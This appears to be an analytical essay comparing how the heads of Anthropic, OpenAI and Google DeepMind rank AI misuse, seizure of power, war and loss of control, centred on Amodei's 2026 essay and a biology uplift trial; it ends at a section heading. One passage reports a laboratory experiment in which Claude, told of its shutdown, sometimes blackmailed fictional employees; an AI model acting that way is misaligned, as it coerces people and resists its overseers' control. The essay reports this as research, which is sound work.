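# How the Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Rank AI Misuse, Authoritarian Power and War

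## The three leaders and how a ranking of dangers can be read

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis head Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). All three have publicly warned that the technology they build could lead to catastrophe. Some of their warnings concern AI systems that escape human control. Others concern what people could do with AI systems that obey them. Terrorists could use AI to kill on a large scale, a government or a company could use it to take power that nobody can check, and states could use it to fight wars.

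Since 2023 the three men have discussed these dangers in essays, speeches and testimony, while their companies have dealt with armed forces, investors and lawmakers. Readers can fairly ask whether each company acts as though its leader's ranking were true, but that question assumes he has ranked the dangers, and often he has only listed them.

### The leaders and their companies

Amodei worked in biology before he turned to AI, a background relevant to what he says about biological weapons. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI researchers. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, but outside shareholders cannot outvote the insiders. The seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,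 but has pared gains since* (2026). The same article reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that pay by how much they use its Claude models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Amazon and Google are among the largest shareholders, and Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic has promised to those two and Microsoft for computing power.

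Altman was a start-up investor before he ran OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He co-founded the company in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls it. Microsoft is one of its largest outside shareholders. OpenAI earns its money mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to build on its models. It has put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

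Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins. Google's parent, Alphabet, wholly owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its revenue from advertising, with cloud computing as a growing second business. Google also owns part of Amodei's company, Anthropic, so it gains when that competitor does well. Fortune (2026) put the stake at roughly 14% in June 2026.

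### Four dangers and where they overlap

Mass-casualty misuse is the use of AI by individuals or small groups to kill or destroy on a large scale, especially with biological weapons. Amodei gives the standard example in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. An AI system guides a person of ordinary skill through making and releasing a pathogen over weeks or months, helping whenever a step goes wrong. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had no such help when it killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Amodei, a contagious agent was beyond the cult's abilities.

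Seizure of power is the use of AI by a government, a company or a small group to gain or keep control that others cannot check. For example, a government could have an AI system read every message in the country and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never said so openly. Authoritarian power is a narrower term for seizure of power by an undemocratic state, at home or over other countries. The narrower term is useful because a leader may fear that the Chinese government will use AI this way without fearing the same of the US government or his own company.

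War means armed conflict between states, including nuclear escalation, that AI causes, worsens or decides. Amodei raises the possibility of a state using powerful AI to find and strike an enemy's nuclear submarines. Those submarines are meant to let a country retaliate after a surprise attack, so a government that expects to lose them has a reason to fire early.

Loss of control, also called misalignment or autonomy risk, is the danger that an AI system will act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. The other dangers come from people giving orders to a system that obeys them.

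These dangers overlap. Amodei describes a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones under AI command that could defeat any army and could also follow every citizen to suppress dissent. Using the swarm against a foreign army would be war, while using it against citizens would be seizure of power, even though the drones and perhaps the handful of people giving the orders would be the same. Similarly, releasing a pathogen would be mass-casualty misuse if a cult did it and war if an army did.

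War has no heading of its own among the five dangers in Amodei's essay. He discusses conquest and nuclear deterrence mainly under the seizing of power, so a ranking based only on headings would understate his concern about war.

### Why the order matters

People who rank the dangers differently will start with different policies. Someone most worried about mass-casualty misuse will begin by restricting access to AI models, with filters that block questions about pathogens and checks on who the customers are. Someone more afraid of a seizure of power at home will want to limit what governments may do with the models, either by law or through usage limits, which are a company's bans on using its products for certain purposes. If the main worry is authoritarian power abroad, the natural step is export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment,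 in this debate mainly to China. If it is war, the natural step is a treaty, which the rival would also have to sign.

A government could try all four, but they conflict. Restricting access leaves the strongest models with a few companies and states, the actors best placed to seize power. Cutting off China's chips is a bad way to start arms talks with China. Amodei wants democracies to have AI weapons so that they can resist autocracies. He acknowledges that those democracies might turn the weapons on their own people, and compares them to an immune system that can attack the body it protects.

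One person can also favour different remedies for different dangers. Amodei doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work, but he sees some chance of it against biological weapons, because dictators do not want bioterrorism either. A leader's ranking of the dangers determines which remedy takes priority when two conflict.

### Five signs of priority

To interpret a leader's ranking of dangers, we need to know what he is ranking by. Dangers differ in how likely they are, how many people they would kill, how soon they will come and how much anyone can do about them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis orders them by time. He starts with cybersecurity, where the trouble has already begun, then moves to nuclear and biological threats that "may soon emerge", and places the problem of controlling self-improving systems "on the horizon". Amodei ranks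 cyberattacks below biological threats, even though criminals and states already use AI for cyberattacks, because he thinks they kill far fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The two men don't necessarily disagree, since they are ranking by different criteria.

Order of mention is the weakest of the five signs a reader can go by. It may be chronological, as with Hassabis, or it may reflect the easiest way to lay out an argument or the interviewer's questions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* summarised a message Amodei published when Anthropic's shares began trading as naming misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, in that order. Yet his firmest promise in the message concerned loss of control. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control".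 The dangers a speaker mentions do show which ones he has in mind, and a danger missing from years of speeches is worth noticing, though perhaps nobody asked him about it.

The space a leader gives to a danger is slightly better evidence, because readers' patience is limited and he has to choose what to cover at length. But writers also say more about what readers doubt. Amodei answers a series of objections about biological weapons partly because sceptics keep raising them, whereas nobody needs persuading that a nuclear war would be bad. The audience matters too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers) in the prospectus that Anthropic filed for investors in October 2026, and judged that the company was playing the danger down. Nine months earlier Amodei, the company's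 chief executive, had published some 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. The difference probably reflects the change of audience more than a change in his opinion.

An explicit comparison is the best evidence a leader's words can give of how he ranks dangers. In his January essay, Amodei numbers misuse for destruction ahead of misuse for seizing power, without saying that the order means anything. He later writes that the seizing of power should worry us "likely substantially more so", so treating the numbering as a ranking would reverse his view. He does say when he is ranking the actors who might seize power, whom he lists "in order of severity". By the same test, a list from Altman or Hassabis counts as a ranking only if he says it is one.

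Comparisons are easy to make, however. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay in part a "novella-length marketing message", because what Amodei thinks humanity needs closely matches what Anthropic sells. Kahn did not accuse him of insincerity, and the match does not prove it, but it does mean that someone who merely profited from the ranking could have written the same words as someone who believed it.

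A leader commits himself further when he asks for a policy, because others can check whether it addresses the danger he describes. Hassabis wants a standards body in the United States to which developers would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Its testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Those tests address misuse and loss of control, but they would not limit what a government does with a model that passes. This does not show that Hassabis is unconcerned about governments, because he may have asked only for what he thought Washington would accept.

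A policy proposal can also reflect self-interest. Amodei wants the United States to sell no advanced chips to China and calls this "perhaps the most important single action we can take". This fits well with a fear of authoritarian power, but it would also slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors, at the expense of chip companies rather than Anthropic. When fear of a danger and commercial interest would both lead to the same policy, an observer cannot tell from the proposal alone which one motivates it.

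The last kind of evidence is decisions that give up money, contracts or political favour. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models. This spending is better evidence of concern about mass-casualty misuse than any amount of writing about it. But the figure is the company's own, and the relevant cost is what remains after any return. Kahn reports that Anthropic's safety work has helped it win business customers, who like reliable models, so some of the expense may be an investment. Refusing work is clearer evidence, which is why contracts with armed forces matter so much to the comparison.

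A company's sacrifices are limited evidence of how it ranks dangers. Making a sacrifice to reduce one danger shows that the company cares about it at least that much, but not that it cares less about another danger that has yet to require a sacrifice. A promise to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence, because only the company's later conduct can show whether it meant it. On listing day, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of new systems without giving in to "business or political pressure". Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

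The three companies can be tested equally hard without blaming their leaders equally for the results, because the leaders have different degrees of control. Amodei and his co-founders hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, so he can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Altman reports to a board, which dismissed him in November 2023, though he returned within days. Hassabis runs one division of a much larger corporation, so a contract that Google signs is stronger evidence about Alphabet's priorities than about his.

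### The 2023 statement as an example

All three leaders signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories call for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction to be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

The sentence explicitly puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, which is quite a bold comparison for three people who sell the technology. "Alongside" is a loose word, though. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes the stronger claim that the risk is "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories signed the sentence, not the headline. Order of mention and space don't help with the ranking here, because AI comes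 first only as the subject and 22 words leave no room for bioweapons, coups or rogue machines.

The sentence the three leaders signed uses pandemics and nuclear war as yardsticks for the risk of extinction from AI, without specifying how AI could cause extinction. A hurried reader might mistake them for the likeliest ways for AI to kill everyone, because an engineered pandemic is the usual example of mass-casualty misuse and nuclear war is the worst form of war. According to a news article on techyes, the sentence was kept so short to avoid disagreement among the people signing it.

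As for policy, "a global priority" is compatible with filters, usage limits, chip bans and treaties. Signing required little. The center checked each name by email or through personal contact, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, hinted at a route to catastrophe in the press release, where he listed "malicious use" among the immediate risks and spoke separately of future AIs that could threaten human existence. The latter sounds like loss of control, but that was his own interpretation of the statement. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis could each have had a different catastrophe in mind and signed in good faith.

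## Amodei's fullest ranking: "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026

Of the three signatories, Amodei has since given the most detailed account of the catastrophes he has in mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, when a new country appears. Each of its 50 million inhabitants is more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and works ten times as fast as anyone else. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of copies of a powerful AI system. When he wrote the essay, he thought such a system could be one or two years away, but that it might take considerably longer.

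Amodei lists five dangers for the adviser to worry about. First, the country might have hostile aims of its own, which is loss of control (he calls it "autonomy risks"). Second, it might take orders from anyone who hires it, including terrorists ("misuse for destruction"). Third, a dictator or a company might own all of it and use it to dominate everyone else ("misuse for seizing power"). Fourth, even if it traded peacefully, it could put much of the world out of work and concentrate wealth in very few hands. Fifth, the speed of change could do harm that nobody planned, for instance if AI systems invented a new religion and converted millions of people to it. The second and third dangers, which correspond to mass-casualty misuse and seizure of power, are the two he explicitly compares.

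### Supposing that the machines obey

Before he discusses misuse, Amodei supposes that someone has solved the autonomy problem, so the geniuses do what people want, and that anyone can rent one. He does this twice more, setting aside all the security dangers before he turns to the economy, and then all the earlier dangers before he turns to indirect effects. He therefore numbers the dangers one to five in the order he sets them aside.

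Because this device sets loss of control aside before misuse is discussed, Amodei never says whether he fears loss of control more or less than the other two dangers. He rejects the claim that AI systems are bound to turn on humanity, or even that first principles make this probable, but he still calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability". He also acknowledges a "genuine tension" between taking the time to build AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies. He proposes to slow the autocracies by denying them chips, so that democracies have time to take some care. That would avoid a choice between the two dangers, but he doesn't say which he would choose if the plan failed.

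Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to the thought experiment. He argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better geniuses, so asking what it would do over several years at the same level of ability is mostly a mistake. Amodei also expects AI to build better AI, and he relies on this when he argues that a leading country could pull away from its rivals. If Mowshowitz is right, the period in which obedient AI of roughly this ability serves humans may be brief, and Amodei's ranking covers only that period. Whoever gives the orders at the start would still have a large say in what comes next.

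### Power ranked above destruction

Amodei's remark that the seizing of power should worry us "likely substantially more so" than destruction takes up only half a sentence.

The ranking is easy to miss, because a few pages earlier Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", meaning the most worrying of the ways small groups could cause destruction. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critical review in the American political magazine Current Affairs, took this to mean that easy access to biological weapons was the threat he worried about most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, whose writers had the essay before publication, quoted the line about biology and his remark that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me", but not the sentence that ranks one danger above the other.

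In a footnote, Amodei explains why he fears large actors when the risk is a seizure of power and small actors when the risk is destruction. To seize power, an actor must be able to overcome everyone else, so he worries most about the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Destruction doesn't take that much strength if causing harm is much easier than defending against it. Defenders then have to worry about the most numerous threats, which are small actors.

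This explains well who threatens what, but not why seizure of power is the worse danger. Amodei never argues for that in one place, and a count of possible deaths would not support him. A dictatorship, however bad, would presumably leave most of its subjects alive, while he thinks a biological attack could kill millions or more. He also discusses "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, and in the worst case mirror life could destroy all life on earth.

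His reasons seem to concern how likely each danger is and how permanent its effects would be. He would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. By contrast, some governments already use AI to watch and repress their citizens, and he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" within China. He also expects a regime that enforces its orders with AI to be extremely difficult to overthrow, whereas survivors of an epidemic could rebuild. Someone who cared mainly about the worst possible case could accept all of this and still rank biological attacks first.

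### The argument about biology

Amodei takes his starting point from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". Destruction on a large scale requires both a motive and an ability. From there the argument has roughly four steps:

1. At present, the people most able to make a biological weapon are among the least likely to want to.
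2. An AI system could give the ability to people who already have the motive.
3. There are enough such people that sooner or later one of them would use it.
4. Once someone has released a contagious agent, defenders will probably respond too slowly to prevent most of the harm.

In support of the first step, Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Anyone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo also had a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who tried and failed to produce anthrax and ebola. Amodei thinks we remember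 such people because they are rare.

An obvious objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that we would expect this whether or not he is right. If a successful attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be able, even if most people who want to kill are not. This is a fair point about selection, but it also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm the negative correlation. He has to rely on an analogy with crimes that require little skill, such as school shootings, which people of lower ability do commit. The analogy is suggestive, but a shooting takes very little time, while the process he has in mind would take weeks or months even with help.

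The second step concerns coaching more than information. Amodei argues that although anyone can download a genome, several key steps and much practical know-how cannot be found online. He is answering sceptics who used to say that Google already offered everything a terrorist needed. For the same reason, he gives little weight to cases where somebody tricks a model into revealing a single fact, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. Anthropic designs its filters to stop extended help with the obscure steps.

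On the third step, Amodei raises what he considers the best objection, that disturbed people may not want to carry out a biological attack. A pathogen might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and months of careful work demand more patience than most violent loners have. He grants that we may "get lucky" but calls this flimsy protection, because motives change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be very patient, and one attacker is enough. Mowshowitz adds that the damage from such incidents follows a power law, meaning that a few events account for most of the harm. Years without an attack are therefore weak reassurance, because the first competent attempt could do enormous damage.

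The last step depends on the fact that a contagious agent spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise very quickly. Amodei supports work on early warning, air purification and faster vaccines, but expects limited results. He also wants a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening would help even if AI did not exist, and he regards it as a complement to safeguards on models.

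### A trial in a real laboratory

Experiments can test the second step most directly. "Uplift" is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Those results led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, as provided for in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it responds to them. Amodei does not describe the measurements in the essay.

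The largest public trial of the question appeared a month later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received a protocol, so participants had to work out which procedures and materials they needed for three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a stand-in that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein, but the sequence of tasks resembles how a biologist would build a virus from its genetic code.

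Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore made no detectable difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did seem to help people get started and get further. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the others. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, fitted after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

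A tripling at a typical laboratory task, the upper end of Amodei's "doubling or tripling", looks unlikely because it falls outside that range, but a doubling falls inside it. The main comparison can't rule out a doubling either, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

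The trial is a very fair test of his claim in that it covers the same period and let participants use Claude Opus 4 with the safety filters switched off. But Anthropic may have measured something different. Most earlier public studies asked people to plan experiments or look up information, and the few laboratory studies were small or short. A model can be much better at answering questions than at helping a beginner do laboratory work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not know enough to notice.

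The researchers made the work easier than a real attack would be by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying the DNA assembly. Other conditions made it harder: the participants worked alone, for four hours a day, after four hours of training in using AI. A determined group might do better, as might trained biologists, whom Amodei also worries about. The trial also doesn't show how much later models help. It therefore doesn't settle whether Amodei was right in January 2026 to think that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a weapon.

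More uplift would not translate directly into more attacks, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently think something besides a lack of laboratory skill is holding attackers back, which is close to the objection Amodei considers best.

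Amodei ranks cyberattacks below biological attacks because they are less deadly and easier to defend against, but the defence can work only if both sides have comparable AI. In another footnote, he warns that if one country had the most powerful AI in the world, other countries might not be able to defend their computers at all. He therefore ranks cyberattacks low as a weapon for small groups but takes them very seriously as a weapon for a dominant state.

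### Four tools and four actors

Amodei begins his argument about power by noting that today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse to be as cruel as they are told to be. AI systems that obeyed every order would remove this limit on what dictators can do.

He describes four tools that would help a government do this. The first is the swarm of armed drones under AI command. The second is surveillance by an AI that could break into almost any computer and make sense of all the messages it found there. The third is propaganda, for which he imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all of their opinions. He takes people's romantic attachments to chatbots as an early sign of how much influence such systems could have. The fourth is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", which could plan diplomacy,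 military campaigns and the best use of the other three tools.

To assess who might use these tools, Amodei considers each actor's access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression. He then lists four kinds of actor "in order of severity".

The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it meets all three conditions. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI-based surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, which must include the United States. They have laws to stop governments from using soldiers and spies against their own citizens, such as the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for policing. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these laws. Amodei adds that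 some democracies are already letting such safeguards erode.

Amodei ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres third. Their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI systems running there, but this would not enable them to develop better ones. He ranks AI companies fourth, and finds it "somewhat awkward" to write this as the head of one. The companies have the expertise and computing power, and some are in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to "brainwash" through their products. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal.

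Mowshowitz calls it "curious" that AI companies rank only fourth. He has a point, since they would come near the top if ranked by access to AI. Amodei relies on the law to hold them back, which is much less reassuring if a company seizes power together with a government. He seems aware of this, because he wants the public to watch the companies' connections with government closely. He also suggests that companies publicly commit to limits, such as not stockpiling military hardware or letting individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably. Ranking democracies second is less convenient for him, because Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

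### War as a route to power

In these lists, war appears mainly as something an aspiring conqueror would do. Amodei mentions nuclear weapons only because a sceptic might say they make conquest impossible, since any country facing an army of drones could threaten a nuclear response.

He is not confident that nuclear deterrence would work. A powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. In a footnote he urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, but he would not assume that this will solve the problem, because nobody knows what a powerful AI could do or which defences would stop it.

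In another footnote, Amodei writes that an attacker might strike even if the defender's nuclear deterrent still works, because a government could hesitate to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even one with a good chance of conquering the country. He adds that the two sides might judge the strength of the deterrent differently, which could make a nuclear conflict harder to avoid.

This last remark is the closest he comes to discussing a war that nobody wants. Nearly everywhere else, the danger he describes is that an aggressor seeking domination will win. Wars also start when governments misread each other, and AI could make this more likely even if nobody is trying to seize power. Such a war might belong under indirect effects, but he does not mention it there. It is therefore fairly clear that Amodei fears conquest, but his essay gives little evidence of how he would rank a war that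 began by mistake.

### The rule for democracies

Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI but also ranks them as the second most serious threat. He therefore proposes that they use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

He says a democracy must never use two of the four tools, AI for mass surveillance of its own people and AI for mass propaganda. He does not think existing American law is enough to prevent this. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, but until now it would have had no practical way to sort through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation against this, or even a constitutional amendment.

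Amodei does not rule out autonomous weapons and strategic advice, because democracies may need them for defence. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since quarrelled over limits of this kind.

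The rule is hard to apply, though it works best for tools whose main purpose is repression. It does not settle the case of a drone army, which would resemble an autocracy's in how few people controlled it, but not necessarily in how it was used. It is also somewhat unclear what democracies may do abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* takes Amodei to approve of the same tools for use by democracies against autocracies, and he does want intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". But he also hopes for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He does not explain how to distinguish permitted disruption from these crimes.

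Another difficulty, raised by The Decoder, is that Anthropic supplies Claude for classified work through partners including Palantir, a data-analysis company that US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. This does not break Amodei's rule, but it shows how a company could help arm a democracy against foreign autocrats while also strengthening the state's power at home.

### Repression at home and danger abroad

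The reviewer in Current Affairs thinks Amodei should judge China's threat to other countries by how aggressive its government is rather than how authoritarian it is, since authoritarianism concerns how a government treats its own people. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI. If we went by aggression, the reviewer argues, we would fear the United States more than China, given a record that runs from the invasion of Vietnam to the recent capture of Venezuela's president.

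The reviewer also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees this as preparation for attack and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The reviewer argues that a coalition of democracies armed with AI could start such a spiral, and compares it to the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War.

The best reply to the first point is that what a country could do matters, whatever it intends now. Amodei writes that if a single country's military controlled the whole "country of geniuses", and nobody else had anything equivalent, it is hard to see how other countries could defend themselves. No government has ever had such an advantage, so past restraint is a poor guide to how one would use it. Amodei also notes that China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, which spreads its methods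 of repression abroad. The reviewer leaves out Taiwan, which Amodei describes as a democracy under cyberattack. Amodei would not be satisfied with a stable peace between armed blocs, because each autocracy could still repress its own population indefinitely, which he counts as a catastrophe in its own right.

I don't think this reply deals with the security dilemma, however.

 

An argument based on what a country is able to do can be made about any country. A Chinese official could make it about a coalition that intended to outmatch autocracies militarily, contain them and degrade them from the inside. If that official also believed that the first country with self-improving AI might keep its lead for good, waiting would look dangerous. Amodei trusts democracies more because of their safeguards, but those safeguards mainly protect a democracy's own citizens, so foreigners have less reason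 to rely on them. He says that China will develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Perhaps China would also race regardless, but that is a claim about Beijing's intentions, and he offers little evidence for it.

### Whether Amodei concedes too much to the race

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about keeping chips from China, though he doubts that talking about the country so adversarially will lead anywhere good. His main complaint is that Amodei gives in to the race. After describing the dangers, Amodei concludes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", and offers a path to "a slight moderation". Mowshowitz finds this hopelessly inadequate because he believes the present path will probably kill everyone. He points out that Amodei does not even propose building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. On this he broadly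 agrees with three other critics of the essay, Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic held that it should act as though AI might prove very hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Amodei now wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before anyone takes much more significant action. However, the 2023 statement was about Anthropic's own conduct, while Amodei asks for this evidence in a passage about when governments should impose rules on others, which slightly weakens the accusation. Amodei still says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs.

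Amodei defends continuing to develop powerful AI by arguing that the recipe is simple, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them. Withholding chips from the autocracies would give the democracies a few years at most, which they could spend on building AI more carefully.

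His pessimism about agreements is the weakest part of this argument. He believes dictators might cooperate against bioterrorism. Presumably they don't want to lose control of their own AI systems either, so they might also cooperate to prevent that. He could answer that they would be giving up far more, because AI could bring them enormous wealth and military strength. That would make a deal harder to reach, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

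Much of this disagreement stems from how the two men rank the dangers. Slowing down in the democracies is very risky if the worst outcome is that the Chinese Communist Party gets powerful AI first, but it could be worth a smaller lead if the worst outcome is that nobody can control the AI. Amodei assumes that loss of control has been solved, then compares seizure of power only with destruction by small groups. To justify staying in the race, he would also have to compare seizure of power with loss of control.

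## How Amodei's order changed between 2023 and late 2026

Amodei came closest to making that comparison in September 2026, when he called on AI companies to slow down. In 2023 he had treated loss of control as a distant problem and had said little about anyone using AI to seize power. Much of the change between those dates was in which dangers he expected soonest.

### Biology first, because it was close

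In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee about the risks of AI, grouped by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as biased answers and misinformation, had arrived or soon would. In two to three years, the medium term, people might use AI for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. In the long term, AI systems that acted more independently might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

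Amodei listed the risks in order of time, but he also ranked them for the senators. He told them that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). For the same reason, he wanted safety tests to give top priority to biological misuse and other national security risks. He did not claim that a biological attack would be worse than losing control of AI, and his description of the two suggests that loss of control would be worse. But he considered it so "abstract and distant" that lawmakers might do best to practise on the nearer dangers.

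Seizure of power hardly comes up in the testimony. Amodei mentions that advances in science and engineering could change the balance of power between nations, and he warns that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology to adversaries with different values. He does not mention governments watching their own citizens. Yet his first policy request is to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to trained models, to maintain America's lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He says the lead would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies.

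Amodei made almost the same argument for chip controls in January 2026, by which time he worried more about seizure of power than about biological attacks. He had therefore wanted the controls before he ranked the dangers this way. A lead over China would help with several dangers at once, if democracies used it as he hopes, so he could change his mind about the worst danger and still support the controls without merely finding new reasons for something he already wanted.

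### How the biological forecast looks now

The forecast came from a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon can't simply be looked up, and the researchers asked whether AI could supply them. The models of 2023 could supply some, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those models, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing steps in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, unless companies added safeguards.

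Because the forecast concerns what AI could do without safeguards, a lack of attacks would not refute it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a better test. In it, mid-2025 models gave beginners no detectable advantage in completing the core tasks. This is evidence against the early end of the forecast window for beginners, but the trial did not cover trained biologists or 2026 models.

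The best evidence for the late end is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where Amodei wrote in June 2026 that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared. With about a month of the three years left, the danger he had forecast had not yet appeared by his own account. Because he had described a risk rather than a certainty, the forecast isn't a clear miss, but it seems to have run a little late.

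His forecast of misuse in cybersecurity, which he had also given the senators, was more accurate. Because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, he was convinced by June 2026 that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He also now thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own, which he had placed in the long term, "may not be far behind" the biological ones. If the dangers arrive almost together, governments can no longer use their expected dates to decide which to address first.

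### The entente and Tegmark's objection

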